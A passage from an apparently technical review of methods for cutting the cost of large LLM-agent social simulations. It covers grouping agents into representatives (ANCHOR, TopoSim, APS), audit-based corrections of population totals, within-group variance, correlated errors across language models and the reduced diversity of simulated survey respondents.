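| Neural network only | yes | yes | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| Both, simple combination | yes | yes | 0.69 | 0.25 | 36.1 |
| Full system | yes | yes | 0.81 | 0.16 | 41.1 |

Grouping without the neural network raised F1 only from 0.62 to 0.66, which is within the reported uncertainty of 0.09 for the individual agents. Adding the neural network without groups also made almost no difference. Most of the gain appeared only when the system had both, and much of it came from the learned weighting of the two estimates, which raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.81.

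Grouping improved the Brier score more, which fell from 0.65 to 0.27 without the neural network. This is plausible, since estimating what share of 250 people will be infected this week is easier than giving a sensible probability for one person. However, the individual LLM agents were a separate system, not the grouped system with parts removed, so other differences may have contributed.

The neural network alone also performed well. It matched the individual LLM agents on F1, had less than half their Brier score, and took 0.6 seconds per step because it made no LLM calls.

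None of these comparisons shows that groups based on responses are better than groups based on attributes. Venkatesh and colleagues removed parts of ANCHOR, but they judged the results by how distinct and internally consistent the groups were. Removing the motifs made the groups less consistent in their motifs, which is almost true by definition. A more informative test would run the same forecasts with four groups defined by age or occupation.

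### How many calls remain

The savings are smaller than the headline suggests. The text of the paper says that LLM calls per step fell from 8,250 to 1,233, a factor of 6.7. Its table of costs instead gives 1,083, 833 or 683 calls, depending on the share α of agents that still get an individual call. With 1,000 agents and α equal to 1, 0.75 or 0.6, all three figures fit the formula

calls = 83 + 1,000α

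The groups need only 83 calls per step, and about 90% of the remaining calls are for individual agents. The number of those calls grows with the population, as in an ordinary simulation.

The baseline also makes unusually many calls, at 8.25 per agent per step. Compared with a simulation that makes one call per agent, 1,083 calls would save nothing and 683 would save 32%. Total text fell only by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, so the remaining calls are not much shorter. The per-step figures also exclude the initial run of every agent through the diagnostic scenarios.

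But F1 was 0.81 at all three values of α, so consulting 1,000 agents instead of 600 made no measurable difference. If the individual calls are unnecessary, the method could run on 83 calls per step, 99% fewer than the baseline. The smallest share that Venkatesh and colleagues report is 60%, so this remains untested.

### TopoSim: groups that last one step

*Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* introduces TopoSim, which avoids the cost of testing agents. It assumes that agents who are about to receive similar input will respond alike, and it forms new groups at every step. Before calling the language model, it gives each agent an update signature with four parts:

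- the agent's structural position in the network
- its current opinion
- its stubbornness
- the mix of opinions it is about to see from its neighbours

The program compares two agents on each part, divides each difference by a tolerance that the researcher chooses, and takes the largest result as the distance between them. Two agents can share a group only if this distance is at most 1, so a difference larger than the tolerance on any one part separates them, however similar they are on the others.

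A group's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members, must be at most 1. Suppose agent B is 0.6 from agent A and 0.7 from agent C, but A and C are 1.3 apart. B can form a group with A or with C, but the three can't form one group. Without this rule, a chain of small differences could put agents with opposite opinions in the same group.

If A and C were only 0.9 apart, all three could share a group. TopoSim would choose B as the representative because B is at most 0.7 from the other two, while A and C are 0.9 from each other. It would then call the language model once, for B, and give the resulting opinion to all three.

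The paper bounds the error of one such step. Let Pᵢ be the probabilities of agent i's next opinion, P_r those of its representative, and D a measure of the difference between them. Then

D(Pᵢ, P_r) ≤ ω(diameter of the group) ≤ ω(1)

The function ω gives the largest possible difference in response between agents whose signatures are a given distance apart. If ω(1) is 0.1 and D is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, an agent that would support a proposal with probability 40% has a representative that would support it with probability between 30% and 50%.

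The proof is short because the paper assumes that such a function exists. ω depends on the language model and the topic and has to be measured, so the bound is only as useful as that measurement. If the model reacts strongly to small changes in its input, ω(1) may be too large for the bound to rule anything out.

The bound also compares probabilities, but the members of a group all share one answer, as the members of a super-individual do. If ten identical agents that each support the proposal with probability 40% are grouped, either all ten support it or none do, yet the bound gives an error of zero.

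### TopoSim's savings and accuracy

The tests used two simulators in which agents exchange opinions, EchoChamberSim and OASIS. In EchoChamberSim, TopoSim reduced the text the language model processed by 43.0% with 50 agents and by 77.3% with 500, since a larger population contains more agents with similar signatures. In OASIS, with 196 agents, the reduction was 91.7% to 93.4%.

Unlike the Singapore study, these tests compared the grouped simulation with a full reference simulation. Polarisation, overall disagreement and the clustering of opinions stayed close to the reference, with typical errors of about 0.1. Individual agents matched it less well, and only 32% held exactly the same opinions throughout in simulations of 50 agents, rising to 54% with 500. For three quarters of agents, the average error was below 0.65 of an opinion level. Some of these differences would occur without grouping,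 since two full runs would also differ.

In a more direct check, agents that TopoSim would have grouped ran separately. With 500 agents, the standard deviation of opinions was below half a level in more than 80% of the groups. This supports the assumption behind the bound for that simulator, although opinions varied more in the remaining groups.

TopoSim was also compared with other ways of grouping the 50 agents. The table gives the average error in the three population measures at the end of the run, and the correlation with the full reference simulation over time:

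| Basis for the groups | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Opinion and stubbornness only | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Network position only | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Standard clustering (k-means) on the same features | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| TopoSim | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Grouping by only one kind of similarity produced larger errors than grouping at random. This may be because randomly chosen representatives are a fair sample of the population, so their errors partly cancel, while groups based on incomplete information can be wrong in a consistent direction. The groups based on one kind of similarity may also have been larger, since their members had fewer conditions to meet. With only 50 agents, the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result suggests that a sensible grouping isn't always better than a random one.

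Standard clustering used the same features as TopoSim but had more than twice the error. It minimises the average distance within groups, so it can leave a few members far from their representative. The limit on group diameter prevents this.

TopoSim did less well when tested against real data. In a simulation of a discussion on the Chinese platform Weibo, with 206 agents, grouping alone reduced computation, but the simulated attitudes gradually diverged from those of the real users. The match improved when TopoSim also changed the prompts to give more weight to influential accounts. That change doesn't depend on grouping, and it also improved the simulation that had no groups.

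### What has to stay the same

The two methods rely on different kinds of similarity. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) makes the distinction precise for an agent that has to plan without knowing which of many models describes another agent. Models that prescribe the same behaviour throughout are behaviourally equivalent, and the planner can merge them without making its plan worse. Models that prescribe the same action at a single time step are action-equivalent. Merging those gives fewer groups, but models in the same group may prescribe different actions at the next step.

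ANCHOR looks for approximate behavioural equivalence. It assumes that agents who responded alike in the diagnostic scenarios will also respond alike in new situations. Their behaviour may change, since the system estimates new rates at every step, but it must change in the same way for all of them. TopoSim requires agents to be similar for only one step. It assumes instead that its four-part signature includes everything that matters for the next response, and that tolerances chosen in one setting still work in another.

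Suppose a landlord and a tenant have the same opinions about climate policy, the same stubbornness and similar neighbours. While the discussion is about climate, both methods can safely group them. If the topic changes to rent control, TopoSim will still group them as long as their signatures match, because the signature doesn't include occupation or housing. ANCHOR will separate them only if one of its scenarios involved rent.

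Such splits can be large. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), agents stated how much they would take from a shared resource for each amount that others might take. Under one condition, 95% of the agents based on a model called Nova said they would take less when others took more. Under another condition, only 51% did, while 27% said they would take more and 22% fitted no type. A group that looked almost uniform under the first condition would have contained agents with opposite responses under the second. Estimating a new rate for the whole group would not fix this, because it would average those responses together.

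Studies of human behaviour suggest that profiles remain useful when the rules change a little. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived profiles from people's behaviour in one set of games and gave them to language-model agents playing games with different rules. A simulated outcome scored 0 if it was no better than an uninformed guess and 100 if it was as close to the real outcome as another sample of people. In public goods games with new rules, the score rose from −1.0 to 65.5 when the profile contained only one feature, how sharply a person withdraws after others behave badly. A profile with every available feature scored 62.5. If the same is true of groups, one well-chosen test may be as useful as a long series of tests, but the best feature depended on the language model used.

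Profiles from a different kind of game could make predictions worse. Na and colleagues also took profiles from a game in which two players each request a sum of money and earn a bonus for asking for slightly less than the other. In public goods games, these profiles scored −68.0, far worse than using no profile. Even within the money-request games, profiles improved predictions of the overall distribution of requests but worsened predictions for particular payoff rules. A researcher who checked only the overall distribution would have missed this, even though simulations are often meant to predict the response to a particular rule.

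Records of AI agents at work show a similar loss between tasks. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, examined 27,803 records from agents based on 80 models, covering tasks such as programming and research. They measured 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote. For 179 features, a model's average was stable within a task. Of these, 118 also passed a lenient test of consistency across tasks, which required an average correlation of 0.3. About a third of the features that were stable within a task were therefore a poor guide to how models would compare on a different one.

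## Checking group predictions against a sample of individuals

Agents that responded alike in tests may respond differently in a new situation. Querying a random sample of a group's members during the run shows whether this has happened, and their responses can also be used to correct the group's total.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 agents in a group would support a proposal. If the representative supports it and its answer is used for every member, the predicted total is 1,000. Querying more agents close to the representative may not help, since they may all support it too. A random sample of 100 agents will contain 60 supporters on average. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 600, with a standard error of just under 50. This works even if the members are very different from one another, but it doesn't predict the individual answers of the 900 agents outside the sample.

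### Correcting a total

Stratified sampling divides a population into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, describe how to turn such samples into an estimate for the whole population. If πᵢ is the probability of selecting agent i, and yᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the estimated share of yes answers among N agents is

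(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summing over the sampled agents

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. The weight 1/πᵢ is the number of agents each sampled agent represents. If the sample includes 20 members of a group of 400, each has a selection probability of 1/20 and counts as 20 agents. If every agent has some chance of selection, the average of the estimate over all possible samples equals the true share.

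The same weights can correct a prediction. Suppose a simulation has two groups, and both representatives say yes. In fact 570 of the 600 agents in group A would say yes, but only 100 of the 400 in group B. An audit queries 20 random agents in each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Predicted yes | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Audited agents who say no | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
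| Agents that each audited agent stands for | 30 | 20 | |
| Correction | −30 | −300 | −330 |
| Corrected yes | 570 | 100 | 670 |

Forty queries were enough to correct the total. The audit in this example happens to match the true shares exactly. Other random samples would give slightly different totals, with a standard error of about 47, still far below the original error of 330.

All 1,000 agents are still recorded as a yes, and 330 of those records are still wrong. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) similarly point out that a correction can improve an average of simulated survey answers without changing any of the answers.

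Statisticians call this method the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that it dates from the 1970s and that prediction-powered inference, a recent method in machine learning, uses the same formula. The corrected total is right on average however bad the predictions are, but its sampling error is larger when the prediction errors vary more between agents.

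In the example above, the predictions do not affect the corrected total. All members of a group have the same prediction, so it cancels out, and the corrected total is the audited share of yes answers multiplied by the size of the group. Predictions reduce the sampling error only if they distinguish between members of the same group.

Predictions that follow the real answers can make a survey's estimate usefully more precise. In an example by Hou and Wang, surveying 100 people and adding predictions for them and for 900 others is as precise as surveying 148 people without predictions. But predictions that vary a lot without following the real answers make the estimate less precise than the survey alone, unless the formula gives them less weight.

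To compare groups, the researcher also needs a separate correction for each one. Subtracting the population's average correction of 33 percentage points from both groups would still give a total of 670, but both groups would appear to have 67% yes answers, when the true figures are 95% and 25%. Mozer proves that a larger audit does not reduce this kind of error.

### How APS combines representatives and audits

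Zheng and colleagues used Adaptive Prototype Simulation (APS) to simulate ten million agents. Each agent has a profile of 19 features from a real survey, such as age, income and social trust. Its prompt also includes its own previous opinion and those of ten neighbours in a fixed network.

Before the first round, the program identifies the outliers, the agents whose profiles are furthest from the median. It then sorts all the others into groups with similar profiles. In every round it does the following:

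1. It queries the language model for several representatives in each group.
2. It gives every other member of the group a weighted average of the answers of the five nearest representatives, with closer ones counting more.
3. It queries the model separately for each outlier, so that no representative's answer replaces the outlier's own.
4. It audits a random sample of the agents from step 2 by querying the model for them too, and uses the differences to correct the population total.
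5. It assigns more representatives in the next round to groups that are large or where the audit found large errors.

With ten million agents, the published settings give about 15,700 representatives, 5,200 outliers and 5,200 audited agents per round. Each representative therefore stands for about 640 agents.

Step 2 records each agent's opinion in two ways. If representatives with 60% of the weight support the government and the rest doubt it, the program adds 0.6 of a supporter and 0.4 of a doubter to the population total. But it stores only "support" as the agent's opinion for the next round's prompts. The stored opinions can therefore exaggerate majorities. If 1,000 agents all have this mix, the total contains 600 supporters, but all 1,000 count as supporters when the program writes their neighbours' prompts.

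The audit leaves these stored opinions unchanged. It corrects only the estimated share of agents who choose each option y:

p̂(y) = (1/N) Σ hᵢ(y) + (1/N) Σ ( ỹᵢ(y) − hᵢ(y) ) / ψᵢ

The first sum covers all N agents, and hᵢ(y) is the weight that agent i's record gives to option y. The second covers only the audited agents, where ỹᵢ(y) is 1 if the model's answer for agent i is y and 0 otherwise, and ψᵢ is the probability of auditing agent i. This is the difference estimator, with interpolated answers as the predictions.

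Zheng and colleagues prove that if every interpolated agent has a known, positive chance of an audit, the estimate matches, on average, the result of querying every agent with the opinions that APS has stored. The program then sets any negative shares to zero and rescales the rest, which can introduce a small bias. The proof does not extend to the full reference simulation, because agents and their neighbours may have held different opinions during that run.

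The bound on the total error therefore has four terms:

error ≤ coverage + propagation + audit + context

- **Coverage** error arises when some agents have no representative close to them.
- **Propagation** error arises when agents with similar profiles answer differently.
- **Audit** error is the random error of a correction based on a limited sample.
- **Context** error arises when stored opinions differ from those in the full reference simulation, so that the prompts differ too.

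An audit can remove the effect of poor coverage and propagation on the current total, but not context error, because the audited agents' prompts contain the same wrong history.

### Results against full reference simulations

In the main test, agents received eight rounds of news about a subway attack. After each, they chose one of five responses, from full trust in the government to a demand for an independent investigation. Zheng and colleagues ran a full reference simulation at every population size and compared the final round. They also adapted two earlier methods, TopoSim and a surrogate from the simulator Light Society. Each result below gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) and then the exact match (higher is better):

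| Agents | Calls by APS | APS | Adapted TopoSim | Adapted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,800 | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.150 / 0.344 | 0.166 / 0.490 |
| 100,000 | 172,000 | 0.021 / 0.639 | 0.153 / 0.338 | 0.179 / 0.486 |
| 1 million | 83,400 | 0.062 / 0.517 | 0.172 / 0.334 | 0.223 / 0.450 |
| 10 million | 209,900 | 0.094 / 0.544 | 0.191 / 0.325 | 0.264 / 0.411 |

APS was the most accurate at every size. At ten million agents, it reduced the number of calls by a factor of 381 but the running time by a factor of only 8.6, because grouping agents and other processing took up most of the remaining time.

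The table doesn't isolate the effect of population size on accuracy. Representatives made up 20% of all agents in the two smaller populations, but only about 0.6% at one million and 0.16% at ten million, which is why APS made fewer calls for a million agents than for 100,000. Zheng and colleagues also switched from GLM-4.7-Flash to GLM-4-Flash for the two largest populations because the latter was free to use. Any of these changes could have caused the higher divergence.

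A second test gave every method the same 15,500 calls for 10,000 agents over eight rounds. These are six of the nine methods:

| Method | Divergence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster assignment: every agent gets its group's majority answer | 0.167 | 0.321 |
| Stratified sampling: reports sampled shares, but stores the majority answer for agents it did not query | 0.088 | 0.515 |
| Interpolation from representatives, without audits | 0.029 | 0.605 |
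| Surrogate fitted to each round's answers | 0.017 | 0.589 |
| Stratified estimation: reports sampled shares and draws the stored answers from them | 0.016 | 0.539 |
| APS | 0.011 | 0.624 |

Cluster assignment and stratified sampling use the same sampling procedure. Reporting the sampled shares instead of only the majority answer roughly halved the divergence. Stratified estimation then reduced it by about another 80%, mainly by changing what the program stores for the next round. If 60% of the sampled agents in a group support the government, the program stores "support" for about 60% of the others instead of all of them. The improvement suggests that exaggerated majorities in the prompts cause much of the error, although stratified estimation also chose its samples slightly differently, which may explain part of the improvement.

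APS had a lower divergence than stratified estimation, 0.011 compared with 0.016, but the difference is too small to mean much. In other tests of the subway scenario with 10,000 agents and the same clustering algorithm, APS's divergence ranged from 0.011 to 0.019, and it was higher with 20,800 calls than with 15,500. Stratified estimation may be just as good for population shares. APS has a clearer advantage for individual agents, matching 62% of them compared with 54% for stratified estimation.

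None of these comparisons includes the simpler alternative of simulating fewer agents in full. With 209,900 calls, one could simulate about 26,000 randomly chosen agents for all eight rounds, each with ten neighbours from the same smaller population. The random error in any share would be around 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat more because neighbours influence each other. The network in this test doesn't depend on the agents' profiles, so a smaller one should behave much like the original. The divergence would therefore probably be far below 0.094. However, a smaller simulation has fewer members of every subgroup and gives no answers for the agents it leaves out.

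### What audits and outlier queries contribute

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of APS while keeping the number of calls the same:

| Part removed | Divergence without it | Divergence with it | Exact match without it | Exact match with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.584 | 0.659 |
| Direct queries for outliers | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.591 | 0.662 |
| More representatives where audits find errors | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.507 | 0.664 |

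The first two tests used 10,000 agents and 12,300 calls. The third used 3,000 agents and six budgets, the largest of which was 16,200 calls. Adaptive allocation helped at all six budgets.

Audits reduced the divergence by about three quarters, so these calls were more useful as random checks than as additional representatives. Audits also improved exact match, although the correction changes no individual state. This is probably because audit results determine where the program places representatives in later rounds.

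The evidence that querying outliers directly helps is weaker. The 95% intervals for the two divergences overlap, at 0.017 to 0.028 without these queries and 0.007 to 0.019 with them. The improvement in exact match amounts to about 710 agents, but there were only 330 outliers, so correct answers for the outliers can explain less than half of it. Removing unusual agents from the groups may have improved the grouping of the rest, or the two runs may have differed for other reasons.

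### Accurate shares with inaccurate individuals

At every population size, between a third and nearly half of the agents ended in a different state than in the full reference simulation. A researcher could use the runs with accurate shares to estimate how many agents distrust the government, but not to identify which ones do.

More direct queries would not fully solve this. In the test with 3,000 agents and 16,200 calls, the program queried the model for about 58% of agents in each round and stored their answers. Without adaptive allocation, only 51% of all agents matched the reference, so some of the agents queried directly must have failed to match it too. This was probably because of context error, since their prompts contained different histories. The model may also have given different answers to identical prompts. Zheng and colleagues used deterministic decoding, in which the model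 always returns its most probable answer, but they don't report how closely two full reference simulations agree.

Context error probably also explains most of the divergence at ten million agents. An audit of 5,200 agents should estimate each share to within about one percentage point, so sampling error alone would produce a divergence far smaller than 0.094. If the audits worked as intended, auditing more agents would hardly have reduced the divergence, but improving the stored opinions might have.

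The same audit is much less precise for individual groups. With ten million agents there were 447 groups, so each had about 12 audited members. If half of a group supports the government, the standard error of the estimated share is about 15 percentage points. The audit would usually miss opinions held by only a few hundred agents.

A surrogate can also predict the population accurately without being the best at predicting individuals. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) describe Light Society, which uses a small neural network to imitate a language model's decisions about whether an agent changes its opinion. They compared versions of the network from different stages of training. The version that best predicted individual answers had an F1 score of 0.843, but its estimate of the share of interactions that changed an opinion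 was off by 7.1 percentage points. A later version with a slightly lower F1 score, 0.835, was off by 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues found a similar result when predicting people's media habits. Adding more details about each person brought the predicted distribution closer to the real one but made the individual predictions less accurate. Researchers therefore have to test a method on the quantity they want the simulation to predict.

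### How far the results extend

The runs with more than 10,000 agents all used the subway scenario. Zheng and colleagues tested three other scenarios with 10,000 agents and six rounds:

| Scenario | Divergence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance cameras | 0.004 | 0.820 |
| Digital healthcare | 0.027 | 0.632 |
| Evacuation before a storm | 0.025 | 0.850 |

The evacuation scenario had the highest exact match but a divergence about six times that of the surveillance scenario. With six other language models, the average divergence over the three scenarios ranged from 0.002 to 0.011. APS therefore seems to work across topics and models when representatives make up a fifth of the population. These tests don't show whether it would work with the much smaller share used for ten million agents.

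The method of grouping matters even with audits. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their standard clustering algorithm with three alternatives, the divergence at 10,000 agents ranged from 0.039 to 0.055. The reported 95% interval at ten million agents, 0.0938 to 0.0942, is narrow because there are so many agents. It doesn't include the variation from running the simulation again with another network, prompt or random seed.

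Deterministic decoding probably made the task easier. If the model sampled its answers, two agents with identical prompts could choose different options, so a representative's answer would predict its neighbours' answers less reliably.

The comparisons with TopoSim and Light Society are weak evidence about the original systems. The adapted TopoSim forms groups by standard clustering and drops the original's limit on group diameter. In *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, this change more than doubled the error.

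The adapted Light Society surrogate receives only an agent's profile and the round number, so its predictions can't depend on the agent's previous opinion or neighbours. Guan and colleagues trained the original on combinations of profiles and opinions. Zheng and colleagues also gave rare answers extra weight in training, which can make a surrogate predict them too often and distort the population shares.

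APS uses the language model's own answers to correct its totals, so any bias in those answers remains. Hou and Wang review the equivalent correction for surveys, in which the audited answers come from people. This correction can remove the model's bias from an estimate, but researchers need a suitable sample of human answers, and a correction for one question may not work for another.

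## Variation inside a group: lasting differences and correlated behaviour

An audit can correct a group's average, but two groups with the same average can still behave very differently. Statisticians measure how much agents differ by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In a population divided into groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = Σ w_g (μ_g − μ)² + Σ w_g σ_g²

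Here w_g is the share of agents in group g, μ_g is the group's average, μ is the average of the whole population, and σ_g² is the variance among the group's members. The first sum is the between-group variance, which a simulation preserves if it gets every group average right. The second is the within-group variance.

In the audit example, 95% of the 600 agents in group A and 25% of the 400 in group B would say yes. The total variance is 0.221, of which 0.118 lies between the groups and 0.103 within them. Group membership therefore accounts for just over half of the variance.

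For a yes-or-no action, a group's average μ_g also determines the variance among its members, μ_g(1 − μ_g), so storing the average is enough for a single round. Over many rounds, though, the average doesn't show whether the same members act every time, or whether many of them act at once.

### The same agents or different ones

Suppose every agent in a group acts with probability 0.1 in each of ten rounds. An agent never acts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so 65% of agents act at least once. If the same tenth of the group always acts and the others never do, only 10% act at least once. The average in each round is identical:

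| Who acts | Share acting in each round | Share acting at least once in ten rounds | Actions per agent that ever acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with probability 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Half the agents, with probability 0.2 | 10% | 45% | 2.2 |
| The same tenth, always | 10% | 10% | 10 |

If pᵢ is agent i's own probability of acting, the within-group variance splits again:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

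The term Var(pᵢ) measures lasting differences between agents, and the other term measures chance variation from round to round. If every agent acts with probability 0.1, the lasting part is 0 and the chance part is 0.09. If the same tenth of the agents always acts and the rest never do, the two values swap. Data from one round can't distinguish these cases because they give only the total, which is 0.09 in both.

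With LLM archetypes, members of a group have no lasting differences. Their actions are drawn separately from one group probability, so every member has the same pᵢ and Var(pᵢ) is zero. Someone who broke quarantine last week is no more likely to break it this week than anyone else in the group. The simulation can therefore produce the right number of violations per week but far too many people who ever commit one. Sorting agents by their past actions as well would restore some of the persistence but create more groups.

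### Failures that coincide

Now suppose that 10,000 agents each fail with probability p = 0.01. The expected number of failures is 100, whether or not the failures are related. To find how much the number varies, add up each agent's variance, p(1 − p), and the covariance of every ordered pair of agents. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, each covariance is ρp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

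Var(failures) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If failures are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10. If ρ is 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 101, so the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100.

A correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice in any one pair of agents, because when one fails, the chance that the other also fails rises from 1% to 2%. But there are almost 100 million ordered pairs, and their small covariances add up.

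Dividing the number of failures by N gives the share of agents that fail, whose variance is

p(1 − p) × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding agents shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition for language models trading in a simulated market, and call the remaining part a "floor".

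Drawing each member's behaviour separately from a known group probability means assuming that ρ, the correlation between members, is zero. If the probability is instead estimated from M queries, all members of the archetype share its sampling error, which acts like a correlation of 1/M. This correlation depends on the researcher's budget, not on how the agents behave.

Very large simulations can therefore look more predictable than they should. Guan and colleagues ran five simulations with a billion agents whose decisions came from a surrogate, and the standard deviation of each opinion's share across runs was at most 0.006% of its mean. In runs with a million agents and live LLM calls for half the interactions, the maximum was 0.14% to 0.34%, depending on the opinion. They attribute the larger spread to the language model's randomness. But under the 1/√N rule, a population a thousand times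 smaller should have about 32 times the spread. The reported increase is 38 to 56 times, so most of the increase could come from population size alone, although the two tests varied different things.

Every run used the same model, topic and instructions, so an error that all agents shared would have appeared in every run. Such an error biases the result without widening the spread. It shows up as variation only when something shared changes, such as the model version.

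### How often language models make the same errors

The formula for the number of failures also shows how many independent agents a correlated population is worth. This effective number, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 agents are equivalent to about 99 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine language models from seven families, which judged how one sentence relates to another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

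Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of multiple-choice results, covering 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time in the smaller collection and 42% in the larger. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

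Using models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairs of 15 open models accept the same false claims. They give the probability that both models are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, joint errors rose slightly. The formula shows why accuracy matters more. If both models err 20% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% instead brings joint errors down to 6.8%.

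Correlated decisions can also produce lasting differences in how people fare. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if 20 companies decided independently. Some of this difference is legitimate, because all companies had the same job description and some applicants suited it better than others. Each company's 25% interview rate doesn't show how many applicants are rejected by every company.

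These studies gave every model the same questions, so differences in difficulty could have made their errors correlate. Kohli found that these differences explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Even so, the correlations don't apply directly to deployed agents that work on different tasks, whose failures are probably less correlated. Agents that run on the same model and receive the same input may have more correlated failures than models from different families.

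It is uncertain how strongly failures correlate among agents that share a base model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that the correlation is close to one. Prompts and chance can make such agents behave differently. The paper's list of shared dependencies is more useful. It includes prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search, any of which can change the behaviour of many agents at once.

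Ross and colleagues measured ordinary correlation and the effect of a shared input. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of this part from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010. The correlation was higher among more capable models, but this result rests on only 21 pairs from the same seven models.

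In one simulated market, traders based on language models usually moved the price towards the true value. But when every trader received commentary that wrongly called the true value too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline in markets with only language-model traders. An estimate of the traders' correlation from ordinary days would have missed most of this risk.

### Simulated people who differ too little

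In simulations of human society, the language model may remove variation before any agents are grouped. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training rewards common expressions over rare ones. In their view, a simulation with the right average but too little variance may still show the general pattern of collective behaviour, but its exact proportions and individual histories are unreliable. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may reveal little about real people.

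For example, in a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses but made the less popular ones far too rarely. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which had real data or published findings to compare with. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found less variation in the simulations than among people.

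Some questions need little variation. Schelling's model, for example, produces segregation even when all agents have the same preferences. But when variation does matter, checking the variance is not always enough. In the ten-round example, all three cases have the right mean and variance in each round, but the share of agents that ever act ranges from 10% to 65%, so a validation has to follow the same agents over time.

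Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the parts of the variance separately. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from 31 attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 questions that the real person had answered. The table gives the average variance of the answers, in units of the variance among people:

| | Total | Predictable from the attributes | Remaining |
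|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Simulated people with similar attributes answer much more alike than real people with similar attributes do. Grouping by these attributes would leave about 81% of the variance within groups for real people, but only about 24% for people simulated by GPT-5-mini. Testing the grouping on simulated people would therefore make it look much safer than it is. Part of the variance left within the human groups is measurement error, but Suchecki and Florès allowed for this and still found that the attributes explained far more of the variance for the models than for people.

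Asking the model again doesn't recover the missing variation. When 1,000 of the simulated respondents were asked each question three times, an average of 82.5% of the variance came from stable differences between respondents and 17.5% from differences between repeated answers. The variance between repeats was only 12% of the human variance that the attributes left unexplained, and it came from chance rather than lasting differences between people.

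Adding randomness can make a simulation less realistic. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated respondents with people who answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. On average, people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. With a Qwen model, common ways to increase diversity, such as more random sampling, invented life stories or an instruction to avoid stereotypes, produced switches in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. A simulated survey of the same people over time would therefore have shown changes of opinion that the real people did not make.

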